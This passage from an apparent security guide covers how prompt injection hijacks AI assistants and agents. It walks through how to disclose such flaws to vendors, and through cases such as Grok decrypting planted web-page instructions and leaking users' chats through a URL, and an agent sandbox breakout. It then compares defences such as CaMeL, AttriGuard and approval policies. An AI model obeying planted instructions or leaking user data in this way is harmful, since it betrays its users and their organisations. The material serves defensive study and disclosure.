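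The report also has to show harm, such as a leak: "The user asked for a summary, and the assistant sent a contract price to an unapproved server without a warning." If the report says only that the assistant repeated a sentence from the email, a busy reviewer may treat it as odd output and close it. The reviewer will want to know what the attacker needed beforehand, what the user did and which data leaked. xAI does not accept a video as the only proof, and Anthropic may close purely theoretical reports.

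Finding the right channel can be hard because many vendors separate security from safety. The security team handles faults in software and infrastructure, while the safety team handles what the model says, including jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse. A hijacked assistant involves both the model, which followed the wrong text, and the product, which let it act. The tester should describe the product's part first and, if the rules are unclear, send the report to both teams and tell each that the other has it. If the attack works on several companies' assistants, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks for a separate report to each company.

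OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a report within three business days. The tester should then propose a publication date in writing. Both companies ask testers to keep quiet during the repair, and neither OpenAI's CVE policy nor Anthropic's bounty rules set a deadline for finishing it. Anthropic asks testers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. A tester who publishes early may lose the reward, and perhaps the legal protection that depends on following the rules.

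When the vendor announces a fix, the tester reruns the original attack as many times as before. If it used to work in 14 runs out of 20 and now fails in all 20, something has almost certainly changed, but the result covers only that attack. The tester needs to test reworded versions and other routes for leaking data separately. The published report should give the dates, the affected product, what could leak and how customers can check for signs of an attack. If the flaw is still unfixed, the report should leave out the text of the working attack.

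### When the vendor runs the software

A vendor can change a hosted assistant without notice, and researchers cannot keep the old version to compare with the new one, as they could with an installed program. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a jailbreak for Google's Gemini that worked well in June 2026 and much less often by August. The security company could not tell whether Google had changed a filter, the model or both. It had not reported the jailbreak, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

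Unannounced changes can also undo a fix. If a vendor trained a model to ignore an attack and then replaces that model, the attack may work again.

Because customers install nothing, they have no version number to check. A CVE partly makes up for this by giving an administrator a specific flaw to ask the vendor about and, if the record includes dates, a period to search in the logs.

Vendors differ in whether they issue CVEs for hosted services. OpenAI (2025) generally issues them for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft has repeatedly assigned them to Copilot flaws it repaired entirely in its own cloud. CVE counts are therefore a bad way to compare the two companies, because a vendor that assigns CVEs to its hosted flaws will look worse than one that repairs them without announcing it. A buyer would learn more from a contract that requires the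 vendor to report any hosted flaw that could have exposed the buyer's data, and the dates of exposure.

### The vendors' rules compared

Researchers who probe a company's systems may be breaking the law or the company's terms, so many programmes offer a safe harbour. *Safe harbor*, by HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, defines this as a statement that good-faith research is authorised and that the organisation will not take legal action over it, but this promise does not bind anyone else.

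| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Security flaws in its systems and software; planted text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with steps that reproduce them | Product flaws with a demonstrated effect on security |
| What is excluded or goes elsewhere | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional private programmes | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which have a separate address | Prompt injection and jailbreaks, which go to the safety team |
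| Rewards | Possible, at OpenAI's discretion | Possible; $100, at its discretion, if the report only leads to a warning in the documentation | $250 to $20,000, depending on severity |
| Safe harbour | Yes, including research on model issues, in bounty rules from 2024 | Yes, for good-faith research within the rules | None in the bounty rules |
| CVEs for hosted services | Generally none | Not mentioned in the bounty rules | Not mentioned in the bounty rules |

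OpenAI is the clearest of the three about hijacked agents. Its 2026 safety bounty explicitly covers prompt injection by third parties and data theft. Its staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so sending it to the wrong one does little harm.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 do not mention prompt injection by name. They cover ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code but exclude issues with the model's "content and responses", so it is unclear whether they cover an assistant that obeys instructions on a web page. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for model safety, which requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anyone who hopes to publish has reason to read that agreement before signing.

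xAI's rules are the least favourable to researchers. X's programme requires test accounts but offers no protection from legal action, and xAI limits the damages a researcher could recover from it to $200.

The Google and Microsoft terms compared here are older ones, which a reporter should check against the current versions. Google (2023) extended its bounty programme to AI products in October 2023, after paying researchers more than $12 million across all its products in 2022. In December 2024, Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000 for qualifying flaws in Copilot and gave researchers a safe harbour.

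### The Grok leak

Adversa's attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, used an ordinary-looking web page containing encrypted text. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the text with its code tool and followed the instructions inside. It then opened an outside web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt the user had typed in that conversation. The user clicked nothing and saw no warning. Filtering only the incoming text would not have revealed the instructions, because they were readable only after Grok decrypted them.

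| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Adversa reported the flaw to xAI directly and through HackerOne; xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix |
| 4 and 10 August | Adversa tried again to reach xAI and got no response |
| 19 August | The attack still worked |
| 20 August | Adversa published its findings without the working text |

On the day of publication, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also described the leak as still live. Five days later, Arntz's *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reported that xAI had taken no action. xAI appears not to have announced a fix by early December, but it could have closed the leak without telling anyone, so the attack may no longer work.

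Adversa demonstrated the attack on the live product and named no victims. Nearly everything known about the attack comes from Adversa, which has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a security platform that it says stops this attack on coding agents. xAI could easily clear up the matter by stating what it changed and when.

Adversa published after 78 days, a little short of the 90 that many researchers allow. Users learned of a risk they could avoid by not asking Grok to read unfamiliar pages, but attackers also learned that encrypted text was worth trying. Withholding the working text reduced the help to attackers but didn't remove it. With two unanswered messages in August and no date from xAI, Adversa had little to gain by waiting another twelve days.

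The split between reporting channels may have contributed to the silence. xAI directs reports of prompt injection to its safety team and reports of product flaws to HackerOne, where the rules exclude "model issues". The Grok leak involved both prompt injection and a product flaw, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the report got lost between the two channels. The company, now called SpaceXSI, still directs researchers to the HackerOne programme and the old xAI email address.

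*Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, published by Embrace The Red in December 2024, describes a leak through images that Grok displayed in X's iPhone app. Embrace The Red says xAI could not reproduce the leak at first, although it worked quite reliably. The web version did not have the flaw, which shows why a report should name the exact product. After several weeks of questions, xAI closed all the researcher's reports as "Informational", a grade for which it pays no reward.

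A case that followed the Adversa report involved Grok Bot, an xAI agent that works on its own cloud computer. Raphael Kahan reported on the Israeli news site ynet in November 2026 that the security firm Profero had used a single planted command to break out of the agent's isolated environment and take full control of the server. An attacker could then have taken over the user's connected email and calendar. Profero reported the flaw on 24 August and found it still open more than 75 days and 240 version updates later. xAI could evidently change the product quickly, so the delay probably had more to do with its priorities or its handling of reports.

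### A flaw with a version number

Customers could track a flaw in Anthropic's Git MCP server, which lets assistants work with the version-control system Git. One of the server's tools, `git_init`, created a code repository in any folder the server could reach, without checking the location, and the server's other tools could then work on that folder. A hijacked agent might therefore have used `git_init` to reach files the operator never meant it to access. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) records that the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 because the server is only supposed to work with existing repositories.

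An operator can confirm that the tool is gone by checking the installed version and reading the public code, which Grok's users cannot do. But every operator has to install the update, whereas xAI could protect all of Grok's users at once.

The CVE also came late. The version number suggests that the fix was released in late September 2025, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) dates the public record to 17 December. An operator who updates only after a CVE alert would have run the flawed version for almost three months longer than necessary. OSV's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025) rates the severity as moderate. As of 18 December, MITRE's record listed no known exploitation.

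PT Security's *Unknown · Git-Mcp-Server · CVE-2025-68143*, a secondary source, lists two fixed versions for this flaw, 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18, while the official record lists only the earlier one. The later version may belong to two other flaws in the same server, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145. Installing 2025.12.18 or later is the safe choice either way. PT Security also warns of attacks that combine `git_init` with another MCP server that handles files, so operators who use both have more reason to update quickly.

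A contributor known as 0dd wrote the fix, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68143*. Open-source projects often depend on such help, and AI tools that find flaws quickly and cheaply can bring them more reports than they have time to handle.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* principles commit it to having people review its reports, suggesting fixes where it can, and sending no more reports than maintainers can handle. Individual reporters can do the same. One verified flaw with a short test and a proposed fix takes a maintainer far less time than ten unverified findings from a scanner.

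### Bug, known limit or customer's choice

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty, it excluded model safety issues because they were "not individual, discrete bugs", as TechTarget reported. By March 2026 it was inviting reports of planted text that hijacks an agent, through a safety programme that also accepts problems that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

One argument for calling prompt injection a bug is that someone who asks Grok for a summary has not agreed to send the conversation to a stranger, and xAI chose to build a product in which a web page could cause that. Adversa argues that every control that would have contained the attack belongs in the software around the model, where engineers can change it. Calling it a bug also gives it an owner and a record, and somebody has to decide when to close it.

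Those who call prompt injection a limit of the technology object to the word "bug" because it implies that a complete fix is possible. Ars Technica argues that language models cannot solve the root cause, and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre expects that there may never be a complete fix. Customers who accept the limit will plan for it, but those who hear that the vendor has patched a prompt injection bug may relax, even though a reworded attack could work the next day. This argument is right about the model, but it does not justify a product that lets a manipulated model contact any server.

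In one mode, Claude Code can edit every file in the working folder without asking, and other software on the computer may later run some of those files. In its bounty rules, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this and doesn't consider it a vulnerability. A good argument for this position is that only the customer knows what is in the folder and how much time approval prompts would take. Some customers also work in a disposable test environment where little can go wrong.

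That argument holds only if the customer had a choice and understood it. EchoLeak's discoverers knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack, so the people exposed to it apparently had no choice. Even when there is a choice, most people may keep the vendor's default. Kahan describes a scan of apps made with Grok Build, an xAI tool that builds apps from written requests. The security company Claroc found 37,571 live apps, of which 35,578 were open to anyone without a login, partly because the default gave access to anyone with the link. Many were probably public on purpose, but Claroc estimated that about a tenth of the open apps contained internal business or personal information. So many open apps are more likely to result from the default than from customers' carelessness.

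In the Grok leak, the model's tendency to follow instructions in web pages was a known weakness, but xAI could still have required the user's approval before the model sent a conversation to an unfamiliar address. The lack of that check is a product flaw by any ordinary definition. A report that describes the missing check and where it should go will be harder for the vendor to dismiss than one that says the model followed a web page's instructions.

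### Four classes of fix

Vendors often announce that they have fixed a flaw without explaining how. The type of fix matters more to a customer than the announcement, because it determines how much an attacker would have to change to make the attack work again.

| Class of fix | Example | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one wording | A filter that recognises the reported text | Does the attack still fail after someone has rewritten it? |
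| Closing one way out | Stopping a preview from loading outside files | What else in the same session can contact an outside computer? |
| Removing a permission | Deleting `git_init` from the Git MCP server | Can any remaining tool, or two of them together, do the same thing? |
| Redesigning the system | Having a model without tools or credentials read untrusted text | If the model obeyed the attacker completely, what could it still do? |

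Blocking a specific wording is a useful stopgap because a vendor can do it within hours. The Grok attack shows the weakness of this fix, since the filter would have to recognise instructions that it cannot read. The tester should have a colleague who has not seen the vendor's explanation reword the attack, because people who know what a filter checks for tend to test only that.

Blocking a route that data can leave by protects against every malicious prompt that relies on that route, however it is worded. But the model still follows the attacker's instructions and may send data out by another route, as happened during Copilot's long series of fixes. The tester should list everything that can make a request, including the browser that displays the answer and the vendor's own background services.

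After researchers got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer, Anthropic stopped Claude's web-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetches (Willison, 2026). Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself, so an unpaid report may still describe a real flaw. This kind of fix is less convenient for users, but an attacker cannot get around it by rewording a prompt, because the software no longer grants the permission.

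The remaining tools still need checking, including those that look harmless. Willison also describes a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The inbox displayed images from outside addresses, so these messages could leak data through the images even though they went only to the user, who already had access to everything in them.

A redesign is the slowest kind of fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on what it called a "more holistic fix" for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. That is sensible if the redesign fixes their shared cause, but each reported bypass may remain usable until then, so a customer should ask which ones still work and whether a temporary block is in place. Once the redesign arrives, the tester can give the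 model the attacker's instructions directly, without wording meant to trick it, and see which harmful actions the surrounding software still allows.

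## Limiting what an AI tool can read, do and send

An operator can limit what a hijacked assistant can do without waiting for the vendor to redesign it. The safest assumption is that some planted text will succeed, so the operator should decide beforehand how much harm it could cause. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker can use a planted instruction to make an agent do anything a user can make it do, and that the model can also do any of those things by mistake.

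The most dependable controls are limits that ordinary software enforces whatever the model produces. Designs that hide outside text from the model making the decisions are nearly as dependable. Having one model check another's actions is weaker, and training, filters and warning text rely most on the model. Human approval relies on the approver paying attention.

### The email assistant, one power at a time

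Suppose the wholesaler's clerk has an assistant that can read mail, search files, open web pages and send messages. The table shows what happens if the firm removes only one of these powers.

| Power removed | Attacks that disappear | Attacks that remain | Uses that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Instructions planted in email; theft of the mailbox | Instructions on web pages or in shared files, which can still lead to theft of files | Summaries, and replies based on earlier messages |
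| Searching files | Theft of stored contracts; instructions planted in shared files | Theft of mail; fraudulent messages from the clerk's account | Answers that compare an email with a contract |
| Opening web pages | Instructions planted on web pages; theft through an address that the assistant opens | Theft by message; fraudulent messages | Reading a linked delivery notice; checking a supplier's website |
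| Sending messages | Theft by message; fraudulent messages | Theft through a web address; misleading summaries | Replies that go out without the clerk |

An assistant that can't send messages can still leak stolen text by putting it into a web address and opening it. To prevent automatic leaks, the firm also has to remove web browsing and stop the display from loading outside images. The assistant could still write summaries, search files and draft replies for the clerk to send by hand, which may be most of what the clerk wanted.

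An attacker could still mislead the clerk through a summary, because the assistant reads text from strangers. No limit on its actions changes that.

### Limits that ordinary software enforces

Removing a whole power is often too blunt. Most firms will want to narrow it instead.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate account with few rights | Access to anything the firm has not shared with the assistant | Misuse of whatever the account can reach | Requests that need an unshared file |
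| Read-only access | Deletions, payments and changes to records | Theft, if the assistant can still contact the outside | Filing, booking and updating records |
| A list of allowed destinations | Messages and web requests to an attacker's own address | Theft through an allowed service that the attacker can also use | First contact with new customers and suppliers |
| No automatic loading of links and images | Theft that the browser completes without a click | Links that the user clicks | Previews and pictures from outside sites |
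| An isolated machine for code | Access to the user's files, keys and internal network | Harm to files that the operator copies in; flaws in the isolation | Code that needs live systems |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Misuse while the key is valid | Long unattended jobs, unless software renews the key |

**Accounts and credentials.** OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential gets an agent into a system but does not settle which actions it may take there. If the assistant has its own account instead of using the clerk's, the firm can give it access to the delivery notes but not the payroll letters. The firm can also tell from the logs which actions were the assistant's. For actions with serious outside effects, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an expiring identity with narrow rights, approval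 beforehand and a check of the result afterwards.

A single broad entry can undermine a list of allowed destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a firm allows outgoing mail in general, a hijacked assistant can still send data out in a plausible email. The lists that failed to protect Copilot included Microsoft's test environments and, judging by the names, sites that individual employees had added.

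*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a gateway checks every tool call before it runs. Any recipient, bank account or web address must appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory, which the software builds before any outside text arrives. High-risk actions, such as deleting something or changing a password, also need a matching word in the request. If the user asks only for a summary, the gateway blocks any deletion. It also blocks messages to a new customer unless the user gives the address.

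The researchers tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. They replayed one prepared sequence of calls for each attack and counted the attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one call. An attacker might reach the same goal with a different sequence of calls, which this test did not cover.

**Links and images.** If an assistant must show web content, its developer can restrict it to loading addresses that a public search engine has already indexed. This would block a new address containing stolen data, such as a contract price, because the address would not be in the index. Embrace The Red reports that Google and OpenAI use this approach and recommends it for Copilot, but warns that an attacker can still leak small amounts of data.

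**Isolated machines.** Isolation works best when the machine holds nothing worth stealing. In a test for *AgentSpy* (2026), researchers added one instruction to an agent's skill that made the agent run a script. The script uploaded the user's private login keys to an outside server and then did the expected job, so the result looked normal. AgentSpy, which watches the requests that programs make to the operating system, raised one alert when a program read a private key and another when it contacted a server that was not on the task's list. These alerts don't depend on what the agent reports about its own work, but they don't stop the upload. An operator can prevent the upload by keeping the keys off the machine and blocking unlisted servers.

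*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such rules by assuming that the attacker had already taken over the model and inserting the malicious tool call directly. Attacks got past the rules in 18 of 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, or about 3%. Because the result didn't depend on whether the attack could manipulate the model, it measures the rules more directly than an ordinary success rate would.

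The other test involved Progent, which checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that Progent cut attack success on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. A model writes some of Progent's rules, so the researchers also wrote an attack meant to get that model to allow the malicious call. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they tried just one such attack, and a better one might work. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

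### Applying the Rule of Two to sessions and teams

Under Meta's Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent has to give up untrusted input, sensitive access or the power to change and send things. Meta shows three ways for an email assistant to do so:

- It reads only mail from trusted senders.
- It works in a test environment with no sensitive data.
- It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

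For the clerk, limiting who the assistant can send mail to is probably the best choice. The test environment would make the assistant useless for real mail, and accepting mail only from trusted senders would not stop an intruder who has taken over a supplier's mailbox.

An agent's permissions may also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) automates this kind of switch. Its software classifies each session by the most sensitive data the agent has read, and never lowers that classification. An agent that has read only public documents can upload a report. If it then queries a confidential database, the query works, but the software blocks any later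 upload. The clerk could research a supplier online and then open its contract, but would need a new session to go back online.

Checking agents one at a time can miss a violation. Suppose one agent reads email, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments. Each has only one of the three properties, but the team has all of them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) traces how text moves between agents. Let *R*(*U*) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, *R*(*P*) the agents that private data can reach, and *C* the agents that can change or send something. The team breaks the rule if any agent belongs to all three sets:

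*R*(*U*) ∩ *R*(*P*) ∩ *C* ≠ ∅

The paper fixes its example team by showing the models only predefined fields from incoming messages, so a sender's free text never reaches an agent.

The Rule of Two limits the worst outcomes, but Meta does not consider it sufficient. It does not prevent false statements in an answer, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

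Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) lets an assistant work with untrusted text without letting that text choose the assistant's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the design.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to find the delivery date in today's email and send it to Dana in the warehouse.

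1. **Plan.** A planning model reads the clerk's request, but no email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. **Read.** When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns only a value, such as a date.
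4. **Tag.** The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
mail = read_mail("today")
date = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", mail)
send_message("Dana", date)
```

If an attacker plants an instruction in the email to forward the supplier contracts, it reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The plan has no step that opens the contracts, and nothing in the email can add one.

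The attacker can still change the date. The tags matter more when a task takes a recipient from outside text, such as when the clerk asks the assistant to reply to the address given in an email. The plan is then correct, but an attacker may have supplied the address. The tag shows that the address came from the email, so a policy can block anything private from being sent there. Separating the two models would not stop this attack without the tags.

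CaMeL trusts the user's request, which is a weakness if someone else wrote part of it. In the SearchLeak attack, a link placed the attacker's text in Copilot as if it were the employee's request. CaMeL's planner would have read that text too. Its tags also miss some indirect leaks. For example, if a plan opens a web page only when a contract price is above a certain amount, the page's owner learns something about the price. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

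Estimates of how much CaMeL hinders an AI assistant vary widely. In the developers' tests with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and used almost three times as much text. In tests by He and colleagues with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 38% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 58% without a defence, and raised the average time per task under attack from 11 seconds to 165. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, since the planner has to write a working program without seeing the data. A firm should test CaMeL with the model it intends to use.

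CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can set out in advance, and is less suited to a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". Some tasks only require the agent to receive one of a few fixed answers. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A separate model with no access to the agent's files or the network reads each report, and software reduces its answer to one of three words set in advance. A malicious report can change which word the agent receives, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, but it cannot add an instruction. This protection fails if the agent also opens the report.

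CaMeL checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the order of steps before anything runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeLoT can detect that a plan has no approval step and send it back to the planner for repair. It has to account for every way a loop might run, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

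### PRUDENTIA: planning for fewer approvals

In designs like CaMeL, when a policy cannot establish that an action is safe, a person has to approve it or the task stops. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an agent called PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that also hides untrusted text from the planner. FIDES lets the planner reveal the text if it must, but consequential actions after that need approval.

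PRUDENTIA's planner has access to the policies and the labels on the data, so it can choose steps that avoid unnecessary approvals. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of text before the planner reads it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a malicious task on the list, that approval covers it too.

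The researchers counted approvals in the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action.

No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but that result depends partly on the assumption that people reject every malicious request. A second test, WASP, used simulated websites and did not need this assumption, because PRUDENTIA required no approvals there. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. However, the tasks suited PRUDENTIA's design, because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post and never needed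 to read the untrusted text.

Labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The software therefore does not let the agent send the reply to Marco on its own. Microsoft has added experimental support for such labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, but only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. Wrong labels would undo the protection, so someone has to decide correctly which sources are trusted.

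The choice of policy can matter as much as the software. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two data-tracking policies in the same system. Without an attack, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other, compared with 83.7% when it had only AgentDojo's built-in defence. *Twin Agent* (2026), by contrast, reports almost no successful attacks and slightly more completed tasks than an undefended agent.

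Real work may be harder than these tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change as the agent learns more. Under attack, GPT-4o completed about half of them with no defence, and every defence added to it sharply reduced that share. An operator should therefore test a design on the firm's own untidy tasks before relying on a published completion rate.

### AttriGuard: testing what caused a tool call

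AttriGuard (March 2026) lets the agent read outside text and plan freely, then tests each tool call before it runs. The test is based on the premise that the user's request should be the main cause of a legitimate call, while an attacker's text has to cause a malicious one.

Ideally, AttriGuard would compare two probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent proposes a call after reading the real text, and *p*₀ the probability if the text still supplied facts but could not steer the agent. The text's effect on the call is

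log *p* − log *p*₀

Suppose the agent would send the contracts with probability 0.9 after reading the email, but only 0.01 without the email's steering. The effect is about 4.5. If the second probability were 0.85, the effect would be less than 0.1, and the email would have made little difference.

Commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the step a second time:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
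2. Another model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. An order to send a report, for instance, turns into a remark that the text calls for one.
3. The agent's model receives the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten text, and proposes its next call.
4. If the second run does not use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool and details match, the call goes ahead. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

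The agent still works from the original text, so a bad rewrite doesn't distort a legitimate message. When the researchers had the agent work from the rewritten text instead, it completed fewer tasks.

AttriGuard stopped every attack in four fixed sets. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 67% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% without a defence, and Llama 3.3 completed 54%, compared with 60%. A task under attack took about 32 seconds on Gemini, nearly three times as long as without a defence but far less than with CaMeL. In a further test, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

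| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases in which the adaptive attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor, a filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON, a detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| Meta SecAlign, a training method | Llama 3.3 70B | 1.6% | 24.6% |
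| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% |

These results make AttriGuard a good candidate for assistants that cannot plan everything in advance. It still depends on models to rewrite text, repeat the step and judge unclear cases, and its developers, He and colleagues, do not claim that it guarantees protection. They also left out attacks that only change what the assistant writes, and tasks in which the user tells the agent to do whatever an outside document says. AttriGuard may also miss attacks that use forged data, such as the fake maintainer's comment that Choi and colleagues used, because the user's own request supports the harmful call.

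### Training, filters and warning text

Training, filters and warnings that remind the model whom to obey are worth having. Most attackers cannot revise their text based on the assistant's responses, so they may have to send the same message to many firms. In He and colleagues' tests on Gemini, PromptArmor cut the success rate of one attack with unrevised text from 33.0% to 0.5%. Preventing hijacks also reduces alarms from the stricter controls.

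These measures can also help where limits on actions cannot. For example, a false summary involves no forbidden tool call, so a filter or a well-trained model may be the only automatic defence against it. Chu's more general reason for combining controls is that one that protects a single part of an agent cannot detect an attack on another part.

There is strong evidence against relying on these defences. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of adaptive attackers, tested twelve published defences of these kinds, and attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time. Good training did not stop repeated attempts from working either. In tests of coding agents, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

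A filter also cannot tell from an email alone whether a claim of authority is legitimate, because that depends on who sent the email and what the user asked for. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test with 8,400 emails in two versions that differed by one clause. One version claimed authority for a request and the other was neutral. The filter Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

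Warning text is the weakest of the three. He and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after the outside text lowered the same attack's success rate only from 33.0% to 28.3%. When they marked the outside text as untrusted, the rate was 34.8%, no better than with no defence. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so an operator may as well include one, but it doesn't justify granting the assistant another permission.

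### Which of 8,000 requests deserve a prompt

Human approval can stop an action that every other control has allowed, but only if the person reads the request. Kolluri and colleagues point out that frequent interruptions lead people to approve without looking.

Suppose a firm's assistants ask for approval before every action, and 200 staff each see 40 requests a day. At ten seconds each, those 8,000 decisions take about 22 hours of staff time a day, and ten seconds isn't long enough to check an attachment. If one of the 8,000 is malicious, the average employee will meet a malicious request about once every 200 working days. Someone who approves everything will almost always be right, so the routine does little to prepare them for a request they should refuse.

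The firm can sort the requests by what would happen if the answer were wrong. The numbers below are invented, but the order would probably be the same in most offices.

| Requests a day | Action | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Read or search within the assistant's own limited access | Allow |
| 1,400 | Save a draft or make a change that staff can undo | Allow and log |
| 520 | Send a message to a colleague or an approved partner | Allow, unless it draws on restricted data |
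| 80 | Write to a new outside recipient, make a payment, change bank details, delete something permanently or widen access | Ask |

That leaves each employee with about two prompts a week. Replying to a stranger's email should require a prompt, even though it feels routine, because the stranger may be the attacker. The software should refuse some requests without prompting. For example, it should refuse to forward a whole mailbox outside the firm if staff would almost never have a good reason to do so.

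The approval prompt has to show the full recipient address, the exact message and attachments, and where the information came from. Ordinary software should generate this prompt from the pending tool call, because if the assistant writes it, an attacker who controls the assistant can make a theft look like a delivery update. For a change of bank details, even an accurate prompt is not enough, because the invoice the clerk is looking at may be fraudulent. A second employee should phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.

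## Running AI tools day to day and responding to an incident

Permissions and approval prompts protect a firm only from the assistants it knows about. A clerk can connect a work mailbox to a consumer chatbot in two minutes, without raising a purchase order or telling the IT department. The operator's routine therefore starts with a list of the assistants its staff use.

### Keeping a register

**List everything in use.** The list should cover assistants, extensions, MCP servers and model keys, including those that staff installed themselves. No single system shows them all, so someone has to look in several places:

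- the login system, for outside apps that staff have let into their mail or files
- browsers, code editors and repositories, for extensions and MCP servers
- cloud accounts and their bills, for model keys and model services
- expense claims, for subscriptions that staff bought themselves

It also helps to ask people which AI tools they use. They will answer more honestly if the firm promises that admitting to using an unapproved tool will lead to a review rather than a reprimand.

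In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. A small firm can get much of the benefit by requiring an administrator's consent before any outside app connects to a work account.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants firms to decide who owns an agent, who approves and monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In a firm of 20 people, one person may do most of this, but the firm still needs a deputy who can stop the assistant in case an attack comes while the owner is on holiday.

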